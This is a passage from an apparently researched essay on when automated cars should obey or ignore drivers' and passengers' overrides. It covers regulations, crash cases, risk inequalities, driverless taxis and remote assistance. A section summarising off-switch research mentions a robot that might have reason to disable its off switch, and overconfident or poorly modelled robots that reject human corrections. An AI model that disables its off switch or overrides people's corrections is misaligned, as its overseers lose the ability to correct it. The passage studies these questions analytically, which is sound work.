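Other provisions limit what can go wrong. The car may cross a lane marking in an emergency only if it has enough information about the traffic in front, beside and behind, and only if crossing is at least as safe as braking. A single perception error "should not induce hazardous event", and the manufacturer must explain how its design prevents this. The car must also record every reduction or suppression of the driver's input. Its time stamps need only be accurate to within a second, and a typical swerve goes wrong in less time than that. However, events with the same time stamp must appear in the order they happened, so an investigator could tell whether the driver had tried to steer away, although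 not exactly when.

### When the software is wrong about the danger

The main objection to suppression is that the software evaluates the driver's input using the same perception that may have caused the conflict. Suppose a camera mistakes a reflection for a car in the next lane, which is actually empty. A ladder falls off the van ahead, and the driver steers towards that lane. The system predicts a collision and holds the car on course for the ladder. Suppression is most likely to block an override wrongly when the system has misread the road, which is also when an override is most useful.

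Inagaki (2018), in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* ("Can machines prevent human-error accidents?"), makes a similar point about what he calls hard protection, in which the machine never lets a person do what it has judged inappropriate. For example, it might lock the steering wheel when another car is approaching in the next lane. Inagaki considers this effective if the machine's judgement is guaranteed to be error-free. He then describes a tanker full of petrol that brakes suddenly just ahead, too close for the driver to stop.

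The tanker example shows that accurate sensors aren't enough. There is a car in the next lane, and moving over might cause a collision, but hitting the tanker could be far worse. The only test in paragraph 6.3.6 is whether the driver's input creates a risk, although the regulation's general duty to avoid preventable collisions should lead designers to consider the risk of staying on course too. A sensible rule would suppress a turn only if staying on course is safer.

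One answer to the objection is to require a second, independent sensor to confirm the danger. If a camera and a radar each report a car that isn't there once in 1,000 cases, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong together once in a million. But if 5% of the camera's false reports have a cause that also produces one in the radar, both will be wrong about once in 20,000 cases. Requiring agreement also means missing more real dangers. If each sensor detects 95% of neighbouring cars, both detect only about 90%. This loss is fairly minor when the system is deciding whether to suppress the driver's steering, because the driver keeps the ordinary override when the sensors disagree.

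Designers can also limit suppression to narrow conditions, such as when the side sensors have tracked a car for several seconds. The case for blocking a turn into an occupied lane is much better than the case for ignoring the driver during an automatic swerve. If the system wrongly blocks a lane change, the car stays in its lane, which is usually safe, and the driver can often brake. A wrong swerve while the steering is disconnected creates a new danger, and the German drivers had less than half a second to stop it.

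A third approach is to let the driver override the system with a stronger or longer input. This suits a blocked lane change, because the driver can keep pulling the wheel for a second or two while the car continues straight ahead. It can work badly in a swerve, as the 22-degree rule shows. A lower angle would return control sooner, but would also let more startled drivers stop a swerve they needed. Force also isn't a reliable sign of good judgement, since drivers in Roche's experiments steered too hard when a sound alerted them to take over.

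### Limits on pilots

Aircraft makers have faced the same choice. On Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, computers limit bank angle and other aspects of flight, and in normal operation the pilot can't exceed those limits however far they move the sidestick. On Boeing's 777, the controls resist a pilot who tries to exceed a limit, but the pilot can still do so by applying enough force.

The Airbus limits are easier to defend than a car's refusal to change lanes, because they depend mainly on measurements of the aircraft's own speed and attitude, while the car has to recognise a vehicle in the next lane. When the aircraft's measurements conflict, the flight computers drop some of the limits and give the pilot more direct control.

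The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when an automatic command relies on one faulty measurement. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a single sensor on each falsely indicated that the nose was too high and software repeatedly adjusted the tail to push it down. Pulling back on the control column interrupted automatic nose-down adjustments of the tail on earlier 737s, but it didn't stop this software on the MAX. The pilots could cut it off with switches, but first they had to work out what was happening.

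Boeing's revised 737 MAX software compares two sensors, acts only once each time it detects the problem, and limits the adjustment so that pilots can always counter it by pulling the column. A car that suppresses steering needs protections at least as strong, because a driver has less than a second to correct a mistaken swerve, while the MAX crews had minutes to find the right switch.

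## How can one calculate whether an override lowers risk?

Obeying a driver's input prevents some crashes and causes others, and so does ignoring it. Which policy is safer depends on how often each kind of crash happens and how severe it is. A short inequality can express this comparison, but road data provide few of the values in it.

### Deriving the test

Imagine two cars that are identical except that one obeys the driver's pedals and steering wheel while the other ignores them. In a critical situation, where a wrong action could cause a crash, five quantities decide which car is safer:

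- $p$ is the chance that the system's action is unsafe, which includes failing to act.
- $d$ is the chance that the driver corrects an unsafe action in time.
- $f$ is the chance that the driver harmfully overrides a correct action.
- $B$ is the average harm that a successful correction averts.
- $C$ is the average harm that a harmful override causes.

If the driver does nothing, the outcome is the same in both cars, so those cases cancel out. This includes every error that the driver fails to notice. The cars differ when the driver corrects an unsafe action, which has probability $p\,d$ and averts $B$, and when the driver harmfully overrides a correct one, which has probability $(1-p)\,f$ and costs $C$. The override therefore lowers expected harm when

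$$p\,d\,B > (1-p)\,f\,C$$

Both kinds of case occur in aviation. *Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, a review of 38 failures, notes that leaving automation on in an emergency has sometimes led to disaster, as has switching it off when the manual recovery was wrong or too slow.

The table uses invented figures for one million critical situations. The driver corrects half of the errors ($d = 0.5$), and a harmful override does as much damage as a correction prevents ($B = C$).

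| | $p$ = 1 in 100 | $p$ = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions by the system | 10,000 | 100 |
| Errors the driver corrects | 5,000 | 50 |
| Correct actions by the system | 990,000 | 999,900 |
| Harmful overrides that would cancel the benefit | 5,000 | 50 |
| Break-even $f$ | about 0.5% | about 0.005% |

If the driver harmfully overrides one correct action in 1,000, the override lowers risk in the first car but raises it in the second, where about 1,000 harmful overrides outweigh 50 corrections. Even with the override, the second car is much safer, with about 1,050 bad outcomes compared with about 5,990 in the first.

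The same test can start from the driver's input. Among overrides that change the outcome, the share that are corrections must exceed $C/(B+C)$. That means more than half if $B$ and $C$ are equal, and more than 95% if $C$ is 20 times $B$, which is the standard an accelerator press had to meet before it should cancel automatic braking.

The inequality leaves out drivers who make a real error worse, such as one who swerves away from a phantom obstacle into an occupied lane. If this happens in 10% of errors and adds as much harm as a correction prevents, the effective value of $d$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The inequality also leaves out drivers who improve on a correct action, for instance by braking harder than the system. Including their overrides would strengthen the case for a car that obeys the driver.

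### Which situations to count

The value of $p$ depends on which situations count as critical. Suppose automatic emergency braking evaluates 10 million objects, of which 100 require emergency braking. It brakes for all 100 and for one in 100,000 of the others. The software classifies 99.999% of the objects correctly, but half of its 200 interventions are false.

$p$ covers only interventions, because the driver has no braking to cancel when the car correctly ignores a bridge. Here $p$ is one half, whereas counting every object would make it one in 100,000 and the override would look almost useless. With $d = 0.5$, the break-even $f$ is then 50% if $B$ and $C$ are equal, or 2.5% if $C$ is 20 times $B$. An override can therefore be valuable even when the software is extremely accurate, if real emergencies are rare enough.

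For a car that drives itself for hours, the calculation should also include accidental overrides in ordinary driving, which add to the harm on the right-hand side.

### When most mistaken overrides are harmless

Drivers often override a correct action without doing harm. If $m$ is the chance that the driver overrides a correct action, and $h$ is the share of those overrides that do harm, then $f = m\,h$. With an invented $h$ of 2% and $p$ = 1 in 100, the driver could interrupt about 25% of correct actions before the override stopped being worthwhile. With $p$ = 1 in 10,000, the limit would be about 0.25%.

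The simulated overtakes in the study by Muslim and colleagues show how hard this is to apply. Drivers interrupted 57 of 276 correct manoeuvres (21%), apparently without danger. Even if none of the 57 interruptions caused harm, the true $h$ could be as high as about 5%, treating the cases as independent. Then $f$ would be about 1%, twice the break-even value at $p$ = 1 in 100. The experiment is therefore consistent with the override either lowering or raising risk, although harm from such slow overtakes would probably be small.

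The average harm is also easy to misestimate. Xiang and colleagues report that people who watched their crash videos judged risk by how bad an accident would be rather than how likely it was, and suggest that drivers might not intervene when the outcome seems minor. If real drivers behave this way, they will mostly correct the serious errors.

For example, suppose half of all errors would each cause 10 units of harm and drivers correct 80% of them, while the other half would each cause 1 unit and drivers correct 20% of them. Corrections then prevent an average of 4.1 units of harm per error. Multiplying the average correction rate, 50%, by the average harm, 5.5 units, gives only 2.75. $B$ must therefore be an average over the errors that drivers correct, not over all errors.

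### When errors become rare

Rearranging the inequality shows how well the driver must distinguish the system's errors from its correct actions:

$$\frac{d}{f} > \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{C}{B}$$

If $B$ and $C$ are equal and $p$ is 1 in 100, the driver must be 99 times as likely to correct an error as to harmfully override a correct action. If $p$ is 1 in 10,000, the ratio must be 9,999.

A driver who rarely sees an error also tends to become less vigilant. If $d$ falls from 50% to 5% as $p$ falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the break-even $f$ drops to about 0.0005%. The limit on harmful overrides is then a thousand times stricter, although errors are only a hundred times rarer.

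An air traffic control experiment supports the assumption that $d$ falls. *Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* describes how Metzger and Parasuraman gave controllers a highly reliable aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft and helped them call out conflicts sooner. In one scenario, the aid missed a conflict because it had no access to a pilot's plan to change course. The controllers noticed the conflict late or not at all, and those who missed it had looked at the radar less often than they did for the same conflict without the aid.

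The errors that remain may also be harder to correct. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argues that automation can expand the problems with human operators rather than eliminate them. She notes that designers who want to remove the operator still leave that person the tasks nobody knows how to automate. If engineers fix the easy errors first, the driver is left with unusual ones, such as when the system misses a half-hidden object in bad light.

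But $f$ may also fall as drivers come to trust the system. *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses simulator data to model when drivers take over from a car that is following another. In the model, evidence for taking over accumulates as the car's driving departs from what the driver would have done, and a distrustful driver may start with more of it. Distrust would therefore make both corrections and mistaken overrides more likely. This suggests that trust changes $d$ and $f$ together, though the model covers ordinary car-following and may not describe a one-second emergency.

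If $d$ and $f$ both fall tenfold, their ratio stays the same. If $p$ falls a hundredfold, the ratio would have to rise about a hundredfold for an override to remain worthwhile. There is no reason to expect more trust alone to raise it that much. A display of what the car has detected might help by making errors easier to recognise without encouraging drivers to interrupt correct actions.

### Adding a filter

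A car can also obey some inputs and block others. If the filter blocks a share $x$ of corrections and a share $y$ of harmful overrides, the remaining override lowers risk when

$$p\,d\,(1-x)\,B > (1-p)\,f\,(1-y)\,C$$

The next table again uses invented figures: 100,000 critical situations with $p$ = 1 in 100, $d = 0.5$ and $f$ = 1%. Each correction is assumed to prevent one crash, and each harmful override to cause one.

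| Filter | Corrections that get through | Harmful overrides that get through | Crashes, compared with ignoring all input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 990 | 490 more |
| Blocks 20% of corrections and 80% of harmful overrides | 400 | 198 | 202 fewer |
| Blocks 90% of corrections and 80% of harmful overrides | 50 | 198 | 148 more |

With the first filter, allowing overrides lowers risk instead of raising it. The second filter is safer than obeying every override, but less safe than ignoring the driver completely. A filter could block too many corrections, as the second does, if it shares the automated system's perception errors. Testing it only on harmful overrides would miss this problem, because both filters block the same share of those. In this example, allowing filtered overrides lowers risk only if the filter blocks less than about 60% of corrections.

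Designers also need to test the filter together with drivers. *Systems with Human Monitors* analyses an automated monitor that alerts a human, who then checks the data and decides what to do. The threshold that best balances detections and false alarms for the monitor alone doesn't give the best performance for the monitor and human together. The same probably applies to a filter, because drivers may respond to a blocked input by pulling harder or giving up.

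### Should the human or the machine decide?

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a more general way to choose between a human and a machine for detecting a failure, by comparing the expected value of their decisions. The calculation requires each one's probability of a miss and of a false alarm, the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions, and the prior probability of a failure.

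In symbols, a comparison with those inputs favours the human when

$$p\,(m_A - m_H)\,B > (1-p)\,(a_H - a_A)\,C$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_H$ are the chances that the automation and the human miss a failure, and $a_A$ and $a_H$ are their chances of a false alarm. If the system fails silently, it never detects its own errors or raises a false alarm about itself, so $m_A = 1$ and $a_A = 0$. Setting $m_H = 1-d$ and $a_H = f$ then gives the override inequality as a special case.

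If the system can detect half of its own errors, $m_A$ is 0.5, and a driver who also misses half does no better than the self-check when only one of them is used. A car can use both, and the driver might catch errors that the self-check misses. The benefit then depends on how many of the same errors both miss.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, ask when a machine may take authority from a driver. They assume that the computer can misjudge both the traffic and the driver's behaviour, and that these two kinds of error are statistically independent. In their first case, the vehicle ahead brakes hard and the driver hasn't reacted. A warning prevents the accident with probability

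$$P(\text{detects danger}) \times P(\text{detects no braking}) \times P(\text{driver responds})$$

Automatic braking depends on only the first two probabilities. Multiplying by a third can't make the product larger, so automatic braking prevents at least as many of these accidents as a warning does. If the three probabilities were 95%, 98% and 60%, a warning would prevent 56% of these accidents and automatic braking 93%.

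In the second case, the driver is about to move into a lane where a faster vehicle is approaching from behind. The car can warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel (which Inagaki and Sheridan call "soft protection"), or ignore the driver's steering for a while (hard protection). By the same reasoning, hard protection prevents the most accidents when the lane change really is unsafe.

That result applies only when there is danger, so it doesn't establish that hard protection is best overall. Inagaki and Sheridan also give the chance of wrongly blocking a safe lane change, but they don't combine the two with the harm from each kind of error and how often lane changes are unsafe. Suppose 1 in 1,000 intended lane changes is unsafe, and the computer detects 95% of those but also blocks 1% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 intended lane changes, it blocks 95 unsafe ones and 999 safe ones.

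If a stiffer wheel would dissuade 70% of drivers from an unsafe lane change, hard protection prevents about 28 more accidents than soft protection. But it also wrongly blocks up to 999 lane changes that drivers could otherwise have completed by pushing harder. Hard protection is better if fewer than about 1 in 35 of those blocks leads to an equally bad accident. That seems likely on an open motorway, but perhaps not where a driver is steering away from something the computer hasn't detected.

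Inagaki and Sheridan cite simulator experiments in which the computer made no errors. Drivers accepted automatic braking but were less willing to accept hard protection, although it prevented more accidents than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people welcome a machine that does what they failed to do, but dislike one that stops them from doing what they want. They suggest letting the human take back authority when necessary, as soft protection does, and say the same idea might help with false braking.

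### The off-switch game

Both analyses take the machine's error rates as given. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) instead ask when a robot that is uncertain about the value of its action should let a human stop it. A planned action has value $U$ to the human, positive if it helps and negative if it harms. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

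The robot can act immediately and bypass the human, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and let the human decide. The gain from letting the human decide, compared with the better of the other two options, is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the chance that the human allows the action, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the robot's uncertainty.

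The override inequality is a simple version of this game. Let $U$ be $-B$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise, and let the human stop a harmful action with probability $d$ and a helpful one with probability $f$. If acting immediately is better than switching off, the formula becomes

$$\Delta = p\,d\,B - (1-p)\,f\,C$$

The robot should therefore defer in exactly the cases where an override lowers expected harm.

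For a perfectly rational human, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot considers both help and harm possible. Such a human stops the action when it would harm and allows it when it would help, which can't be worse on average than always allowing it or always stopping it. A robot that is certain its action helps gains nothing by deferring, and does worse if the human might stop the action anyway.

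Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then allow for a human who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake:

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

A larger $\beta$ means a less rational human. If the robot's uncertainty follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{correction})$$

A correction here means the human reverses the robot's best guess, and $\pi'$ measures how strongly the human's choice responds to the value of the action. The first term is the benefit of choices that depend on $U$, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the loss from deferring if the human pressed the switch at random. The proof uses a standard identity for normal distributions to split the average of $\pi(U)\,U$ into these two effects.

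For example, let $\mu$ and $\beta$ both be 1. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the action has about a 2% chance of being harmful, and deferring loses about 0.23 units of value. If $\sigma$ is 2, the chance of harm is about 31%, and deferring to the same human gains about 0.21. How rational the human must be therefore depends on how uncertain the robot is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

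The result doesn't depend entirely on those curves. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any distribution of beliefs and human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. It also calls the normal distribution and the formula for human error typically unrealistic. Drivers, for instance, can make mistakes even when a lot is at stake.

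Other assumptions fit driving less well. The human in the game knows the value of the action, while a driver looking up from a book may not know whether the next lane is clear. The robot also learns about that value only from the human's choice, but a car can collect more sensor data. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might have a reason to disable the switch, learn more and then decide.

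The analysis also depends on the robot estimating its uncertainty correctly. Suppose a car's actions are unsafe in 1 of 100 critical situations, but its software estimates 1 in 10,000. With $d = 0.5$, $f$ = 0.1% and equal harms, obeying the driver lowers risk, but the overconfident software would calculate that ignoring the driver is safer and reject corrections it needs. Exaggerating the uncertainty to avoid this makes the robot less useful, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show. A carmaker should use error rates measured in independent tests rather than the software's own confidence.

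### When should a robot disobey?

The override inequality compares obeying every input with obeying none, but a robot could also decide case by case. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who gives a robot a series of orders. The human knows what they want but sometimes orders the wrong action. The robot infers the human's preferences from all the orders so far, then chooses whether to obey the latest one.

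If a robot has a correct model of the human, infers the human's preferences from their orders, and chooses the action with the highest expected value, it never does worse on average than a robot that always obeys, because the ordered action is always among its options. It obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. In that case, every set of preferences that fits the past orders also ranks the latest ordered action highest, so that action has the highest expected value.

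A less rational human leaves more room for improvement, but their orders also reveal less about what they want. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, the robot's advantage with such a human eventually becomes larger but takes longer to develop. This delay is a problem for cars because a driver might make only a few emergency inputs in a lifetime.

The robot can do worse than one that always obeys if its model leaves out something the human cares about. Suppose a driver brakes because a ball has rolled into the road and a child may follow. If the software doesn't represent that possibility, braking on an empty road looks like a mistake. In the simulations, robots that lacked relevant features disobeyed too often, which sometimes lost value. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient and still outperformed robots that always obeyed.

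Misjudging how rational the human is can matter less. One of the robots chooses the preferences that make the observed orders most likely, without any prior assumptions about them. A wrong estimate of how error-prone the human is doesn't change this robot's actions, because it only rescales the estimated preferences and the same option still ranks highest. The theoretically best robot uses prior assumptions, and a wrong estimate can change its actions.

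Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys the human's first orders and checks whether it would have followed them based on its own model. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulations with a ten-order trial period, this improved the results of robots with missing features without hurting the other robots in the long run.

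Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are reliable. For cars, this supports filtering the driver's overrides only where the designers have good evidence that the filter recognises the driver's reasons. It gives less support to obeying a driver who is asleep or has pressed the wrong pedal, because they assume that orders carry information about what the human wants. One of their examples is a child who accidentally turns on manual driving, which they say a car shouldn't allow.

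### Which numbers road data can supply

No published road study seems to give all five quantities for the same system. The closest evidence covers them separately and in different situations.

| Quantity | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| $p$, system errors | On British roads, three cars showed the wrong speed limit after about 10% to 26% of changes | The error rate for emergency braking and steering |
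| $d$, timely corrections | On Phoenix highways, 20 of 20 attentive drivers corrected a staged steering error | How often drivers would be attentive when a real error occurred |
| $f$, harmful overrides | None from roads; on a test track, 2 of 34 drivers interrupted a correct manoeuvre, both safely | Overrides of correct emergency manoeuvres in traffic |
| $B$ and $C$, harm averted and caused | Recordings show what happened after an override | What would have happened without it |

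Measuring a very small $f$ directly would take an enormous amount of driving. To show with 95% confidence that $f$ is below 0.5%, researchers would need about 600 correct critical actions with no harmful overrides. To show that it is below 0.005%, they would need about 60,000. If a car met one critical situation every 500,000 kilometres (an invented figure), the first limit would require 300 million kilometres of driving and the second 30 billion.

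A carmaker could run this test without measuring $p$, $d$ and $f$ separately. It could take a representative sample of recorded overrides, simulate what the system would have done without each one, and compare the total harm the overrides averted with the total harm they caused. Takeover recordings leave out errors that nobody corrected, but those errors don't affect this comparison. The simulation would need better information about the road than the car had at the time. Otherwise, it would repeat the system's mistake and count a correction as a harmful override.

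## Is a vehicle safer with no pedals or steering wheel?

A driverless taxi may carry passengers who are asleep, drunk or too young to drive. If the taxi has a steering wheel, any of them could grab it. Removing the wheel and pedals prevents this, but then nobody aboard can steer or brake when the software makes a mistake.

Most driverless taxis still have pedals and a steering wheel. Waymo, the largest American operator, uses converted production cars, and passengers are not supposed to touch the controls. Zoox built a vehicle from scratch with no driver's seat, steering wheel or pedals. Both companies' vehicles have Level 4 automation, so nobody aboard has to watch the road.

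### Why a passenger makes a poor backup driver

The drivers in the experiments described earlier sat behind the wheel and knew they might have to act, but up to 89% of takeovers still failed when TU Dresden's participants were using a tablet. A taxi passenger, by contrast, may be in the back seat and have no driving licence.

As an invented example, suppose the system acts unsafely in 1 of 1,000 critical situations, a passenger corrects 2% of those errors in time, and a harmful override does as much damage as a correction prevents. By the override inequality, a steering wheel then lowers risk only if passengers harmfully override fewer than about 1 in 50,000 correct actions.

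Passengers can also move the controls by accident during ordinary driving, for example when a child climbs into the front or a bag slides onto a pedal. If this happened on one trip in 100,000, a fleet making 500,000 trips a week would average five incidents a week.

A carmaker can prevent most of this interference without removing the pedals or steering wheel. ISO/SAE's definitions allow a Level 4 design to stop the user from taking over, so the car could ignore the controls while the automation is driving and unlock them when it has stopped. This works best with electronic steering, because with a mechanical column a strong passenger could still turn the wheel against the motor.

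Another argument for removal is that a company may accept weaker software if a human can override it, and it can't rely on an occupant to brake if the vehicle has no pedals. The introduction to UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, says that a system may not fully comply with every country's traffic rules during certain manoeuvres, but that the driver's continued involvement is deemed to compensate. Uber relied on its operator in a similar way in Tempe when it disabled the test car's emergency braking.

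The new UN rules for automated driving are correspondingly stricter. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group that commented on a draft, the system's driving "shall not cause collisions" and must comply with traffic rules. The group objects that no system can meet an absolute ban on causing collisions, since sensors can be obscured and other road users can be unpredictable. It would prefer a ban on unreasonable risk. Either standard requires more of the software than one that lets a driver make up for what the software can't do.

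Removing the steering wheel and pedals doesn't by itself improve the software. It gives companies a stronger reason not to release a bad system, but a company under commercial pressure may release one anyway, and its passengers then can't steer or brake to avoid a crash.

### What nobody aboard can correct

Passengers are most useful when an error is slow and obvious. Suppose a driverless taxi turns towards a flooded underpass because its sensors register the water as a smooth road. The passenger can see the water from 100 metres away, which leaves nine seconds at 40 km/h, and needs no driving skill to know that the car should stop. The software has detected nothing wrong and won't stop by itself, so the passenger needs a brake pedal within reach or some other way to stop the car.

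A vehicle without controls is also hard to move once it has stopped. A firefighter can get into a driverless Waymo taxi that is blocking a street and drive it away if the company unlocks the controls, but can't do that with a vehicle that has none. Under guidance the UK proposed in April 2026 for the new UN rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the automated system needs a strategy for responding to instructions from police and other road safety agents, such as to pull over or move out of the way. The manufacturer may also let the agent drive or have a remote worker intervene. Letting the agent drive a vehicle without a wheel would require something like a plug-in controller.

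Safety standards cover how a vehicle stops more fully than what happens next. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper about leaving the stopped state, notes that the main standards cover fallback mechanisms and the manoeuvre that stops the vehicle. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in September 2026 the UK listed what the vehicle must do after such a stop among the open questions for UN regulators.

Controls that unlock only when the vehicle is stopped would let someone move a stranded vehicle while still preventing passengers from interfering during the drive. They wouldn't help in the flooded underpass case, because the passenger would need to take over while the vehicle was moving.

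### What replaces the controls

Vehicles without a driver depend on four substitutes, and operators usually combine several of them.

| Substitute | Who steers and brakes | What it can correct | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger's stop request | The automated system | A slow error that the passenger notices, or a medical emergency | The vehicle may stop in a dangerous place |
| Remote assistance | The automated system, using a remote worker's information | A scene the software can't interpret | A late or wrong answer |
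| Remote driving | The remote worker | A vehicle that can't continue by itself | Delay, a limited view or a lost connection |
| Automatic safe stop | The automated system | A fault or limit that the system detects | It doesn't respond to silent failures |

A stop button is the closest substitute for a pedal, although it works more slowly. Waymo's passengers, for example, can use a screen or the phone app to ask the car to pull over. Suppose a passenger at 50 km/h takes three seconds to notice an error, find the button and press it. The car travels about 42 metres in that time. If it then brakes gently at 2 m/s², it needs another 48 metres and stops about ten seconds after the error began. Braking at 7 m/s² would shorten the total distance from 90 to 55 metres. A stop button can therefore keep a car out of a flooded underpass, but it is too slow to correct a mistaken swerve.

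A stop button also can't help when the car needs to keep moving. If a car has already stopped on a railway crossing, pressing "stop" changes nothing. American crossing signals must give at least 20 seconds' warning before a train arrives, which is enough time for a person with an accelerator to drive off the tracks. Stopping is also dangerous in a motorway lane, in a smoky tunnel or in front of an ambulance.

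How a vehicle should respond to the button depends on where the vehicle is. As with a pedal override, stopping at once lowers expected harm only if the share of presses that are justified exceeds $C/(B+C)$, where $B$ is now the harm that a justified stop prevents and $C$ is the harm that an unnecessary stop causes. On a quiet street, $C$ might be a tenth of $B$, so stopping is worthwhile if more than about 9% of presses are justified. In a motorway lane, $C$ might be twice $B$, so more than two-thirds would have to be justified. A well-designed car would stop almost at once on the street but drive on to the next exit or shoulder on the motorway. Passengers need to know this, or they may think the button is broken.

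A button could do more than stop the car. Herrmann describes ways to intervene in automated parking that fall between an emergency stop and full control, such as telling the car to change direction further from a tree. A taxi could offer "wait here" or "don't take this road". These requests would let a passenger correct some errors without steering. The car could reject a request if its sensors detected a danger, but it might reject a safe one if its perception were wrong.

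### When the automatic stop goes wrong

An automatic safe stop is the most important substitute for pedals and a steering wheel because it works even if no one notices the problem. It depends on the software detecting that it can't continue and choosing a safe place to stop.

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull out of the lane, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking a lane, but here the car needed to stay where it was. The taxi had a steering wheel, but nobody was inside to use the controls.

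To address this danger, the UN draft that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation reviewed requires a vehicle to stay still after a collision unless a road safety agent directs otherwise. The group points out that emergency services may be far away in parts of the United States. Staying still is a good default when somebody may be under the car, but after a minor bump on a railway crossing, it could leave the vehicle in the path of a train with no agent there to direct it away. If the vehicle had controls, a passenger could at least try to move it.

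The choice of stopping place can also cause a later crash. Counting a stop as a success as soon as the car is stationary would miss a lorry that hits it a minute later. In July 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a group working on guidance for the new UN rules removed draft provisions about the chosen stop location and postponed to its next phase the question of what to do when that location may have contributed to a collision.

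### A human somewhere else

Remote workers can do some of what a passenger can't, because the company can train them and require them to watch. In remote assistance, the worker supplies information, such as which side of a parked lorry to pass, while the automated system keeps driving. In remote driving, the worker steers and brakes. A UK paper of October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, distinguishes these from remote fleet management, in which staff observe the vehicles, and remote termination, which disables the automation.

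Delay matters most in remote driving. If the video takes time to reach the worker and the command takes time to return, the car travels

$$s = v\,(t_{\text{link}} + t_{\text{worker}})$$

before it responds, where $v$ is its speed. With a total link delay of 0.3 seconds and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a car at 10 km/h travels 5 metres. At 50 km/h, it travels 25. This makes remote driving reasonable for moving a stuck vehicle slowly, but a poor way to correct an error in traffic. The worker also can't feel the car move and may not see a low post beside it if the cameras don't cover that spot.

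With remote assistance, a half-second delay hardly matters because the automated system can keep braking for anything that appears, but the wait for an available worker can matter a great deal. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's cars requested confirmation at dark traffic lights at the same time. Waymo later said the resulting backlog delayed some answers and contributed to congestion. A few workers can serve a fleet whose vehicles need help at different times, but a blackout, flood or earthquake makes many vehicles need help at once, when emergency services most need clear roads.

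Remote workers can also be wrong. In January 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco ran a red light after a remote worker gave it an incorrect command, and a moped rider entering the junction lost control and fell. The error resembles a harmful override by a driver, though the person who made it was outside the car. Estimating how often this happens would require the number of answers that remote workers gave and an independent check of how many were wrong.

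Whether a car should follow a remote worker's answer depends on whether the worker or the software is more likely to be right about that question. Suppose a worker answers 98% of questions correctly (the figures here are invented). If the software would get 90% of those scenes right, following the worker cuts errors from 10% to 2%. If the question is about a traffic light that the software reads correctly 99.9% of the time, following the worker raises errors from 0.1% to 2%. The car should therefore treat the answer as evidence about what the worker can judge better, and should still stop for a red light it has clearly detected.

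It isn't always clear when a car is allowed to wait for human help. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) examines a German law that requires an autonomous vehicle to put itself into a state that minimises risk when it reaches a system limit, has a relevant malfunction or comes to the edge of its permitted operating range. A car that needs a human's help may already meet one of these conditions, depending on how one interprets them. It would then have to stop safely by itself instead of relying on the human's answer.

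It seems right to require that the car be able to make that stop before it asks for help, because the connection can fail. A slow reply from a remote worker then delays the journey but doesn't endanger anyone. This doesn't work if the car stops on railway tracks, so the software has to keep the car from entering a crossing unless it can clear the far side.

### The two UN instruments of June 2026

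On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Regulation 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) is a parallel text that countries, including the United States, can adopt into their own law. Both require the manufacturer to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent human.

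In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of the parties do so, it takes effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said instead that the regulation should enter into force in about a month.

The rules divide automated features by whether they need a fallback user, a person who must take over on request. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explainer by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, uses ADSF-1 for features that need this user and ADSF-2 for those that don't. An ADSF-1 feature must check that the user is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, it must bring the vehicle to a safe stop, which the rules call a mitigated risk condition. An ADSF-2 feature must reach that condition without relying on anyone.

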